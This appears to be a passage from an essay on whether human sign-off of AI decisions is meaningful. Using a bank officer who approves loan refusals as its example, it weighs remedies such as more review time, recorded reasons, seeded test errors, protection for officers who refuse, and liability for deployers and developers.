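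Some errors don't show up in any single file. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare model that measured how ill patients were by their past costs. The US health system has spent less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A doctor approving its scores one at a time could have found each one plausible. Gaube and colleagues therefore want at least two more layers of oversight behind the person who reviews single outputs: people who monitor the system's results over time, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. At the bank, only somebody who compares thousands of refusals would notice that the system turns away too many self-employed applicants.

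### Who has to answer, and who has to pay

Being answerable means having to explain and justify a decision. A signature gives the applicant a person to contact, which an unattended system does not. But an officer who had 20 seconds for the case can only reply that the system recommended refusal, which the applicant already knew. A contact is useful if that person, or someone they can call on, can reopen the case.

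American patients rarely use such a route when health insurers deny their claims. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), by the health policy organisation KFF, patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims denied by insurers on the federal marketplace. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials and reversed 44%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the unappealed denials were probably wrong less often, but those that were wrong stayed in place. A right to human review after a refusal, like Colorado's, may therefore do little for the many people who don't use it, even if it greatly helps those who do.

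Approving each action makes even less sense for AI agents that take many small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour, replying, arranging meetings and declining requests. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every message, but she might notice a breach of confidentiality too late if she only looked at overall patterns. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules.

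Baum and colleagues also argue that she should have to explain what the agent does, even if she isn't to blame for it, because she had the chance to take precautions. At the bank, this duty would fall on whoever decides which refusals the system may issue alone. That person can say why the bank chose those rules, which the signing officer usually cannot. The proposal is philosophical, and it remains to be seen whether naming such a person makes banks more careful.

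The signature matters less for legal liability than it seems to. In Colorado discrimination cases, the bank and the developer share the fault whether or not an officer signed. The signature can still be used as evidence. If the officer had time to read the file but ignored it, that points to carelessness by the bank's staff, while a record of 1,440 signatures a day points to the way the bank organised the work.

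Dividing fault also doesn't ensure that each party can pay its share. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the bank and 30% on a developer that has gone bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the applicant gets $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the bank. Colorado's law does not extend this kind of liability beyond what existing law allows. Nguyen and colleagues favour it for careless deployers and users. One worry is that jurors who know the financial consequences might change their verdict to avoid them. In the last stage of their experiment, the researchers explained such rules to the mock jurors and showed them what their percentages would mean in money. The jurors rarely moved anyone's share across a threshold that would have changed who had to pay.

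### Reassuring the public

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Many people want the same thing, and participants in the experiments on manual controls liked having the option to take over. But the bank in the example could claim to meet such a principle, because a person approves every refusal. A signature may reassure applicants equally whether the officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on the file, because they can't tell the difference from the signature.

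Human sign-off can easily give false reassurance. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations can come to treat risk management activities as an end in themselves, whether or not they reduce the risk. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed.

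A signature requirement can also put pressure on a company by giving outsiders a standard to check it against. Cigna's practice became a scandal partly because readers expected a doctor's refusal to involve some medical judgment, and the records showed that doctors had spent only 1.2 seconds per claim. But this pressure depends on somebody getting the records. A bank that wanted public trust could publish how long its officers spend on each case and what share of test errors they catch.

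### Comparing the remedies

The table lists six ways to make sign-off more than a formality, with the condition that each would mainly restore.

| Remedy | Condition it restores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real power to refuse or delay | Causal power | Field evidence that staff use the power to override; effect of adding a power to delay inferred |
| More time and smaller caseloads | Epistemic access and self-control | Partly tested: making people think first reduces over-reliance |
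| Recorded reasons | Self-control and epistemic access | Related forms of accountability tested in the laboratory |
| Seeded test errors | Self-control and epistemic access | Tested in training, with mixed results for training overall |
| Protection for justified refusals | Fitting intentions | Inferred from vignettes about radiologists |
| Liability for deployers and developers | None directly; gives companies a reason to restore all four | Jurors' verdicts tested; companies' behaviour not |

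The power to delay a case would help the officer most immediately, because the officer could find out more instead of choosing between two uninformed decisions. The child welfare study suggests that staff who can override a system do so when they have grounds. Most of the evidence that control changes blame comes from vignettes such as the hospital triage case, and the drone experiment measured how responsible overseers felt. Neither shows that officers who can delay a case make fewer mistakes. The power to delay would also do little on its own for someone with 1,440 files to finish by evening.

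Reviewing 1,440 cases at five minutes each would take 120 hours, so the bank would need 15 officers instead of one. If a reliable test could pick out the 20% of recommendations that are doubtful, only 288 files would need a proper reading, which is a day's work for three officers. The bank would then have to admit that no human had reviewed the other 80%, and those applicants would depend on appeals and on someone monitoring the overall results. This still seems better than collecting 1,440 meaningless signatures.

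How people use the time matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think about a case before they could rely on an AI's suggestion. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. A bank could have officers record their own view before showing them the AI's recommendation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that overseers need a stimulating task and some autonomy to stay attentive. Smaller caseloads alone might not be enough if the work remains dull.

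Requiring officers to record their reasons is easy but can backfire. If they have to write a report only when they reject a recommendation, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and Sterz and colleagues warn that officers who can't put their doubts into words may keep quiet. The bank should therefore ask for a reason whether officers accept or reject the recommendation. Accountability can help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid, and those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Having to write down a reason may not make officers feel accountable in the same way, especially if nobody reads it.

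Seeded errors are wrong recommendations that the bank plants among the real ones and removes before they affect anyone. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who met system errors during training became better at spotting them later, though they note that the benefits of training are inconsistent across studies. The bank can also use seeded errors to estimate what share of errors an officer catches, which approval rates can't show. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to tell an officer who reads the files from one who doesn't. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or officers will learn to spot only the tests.

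Protecting officers who justify their refusals is meant to remove the incentive to agree with the system. An officer would not be penalized for rejecting a recommendation after a documented check, even if the system turned out to be right. The support for this comes from mock jurors, who found against a radiologist less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice. That shows how observers might react, but not whether protected reviewers would disagree more often or more wisely. A bank could test this by protecting half of its officers and comparing how many errors planted as a test each group catches.

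The officer can't introduce any of these remedies alone, since the bank controls the caseload, the software and the bonuses, and the developer controls what information the system gives about its recommendations. Liability for deployers and developers puts the cost of failure on those who can change these conditions, but whether it leads them to do so is unknown. It might also lead a bank to add more signatures, if its lawyers think they would help in court. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought under the new law and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation. Those figures will show how often the state enforces the law, but not how many qualified applicants banks still refuse.
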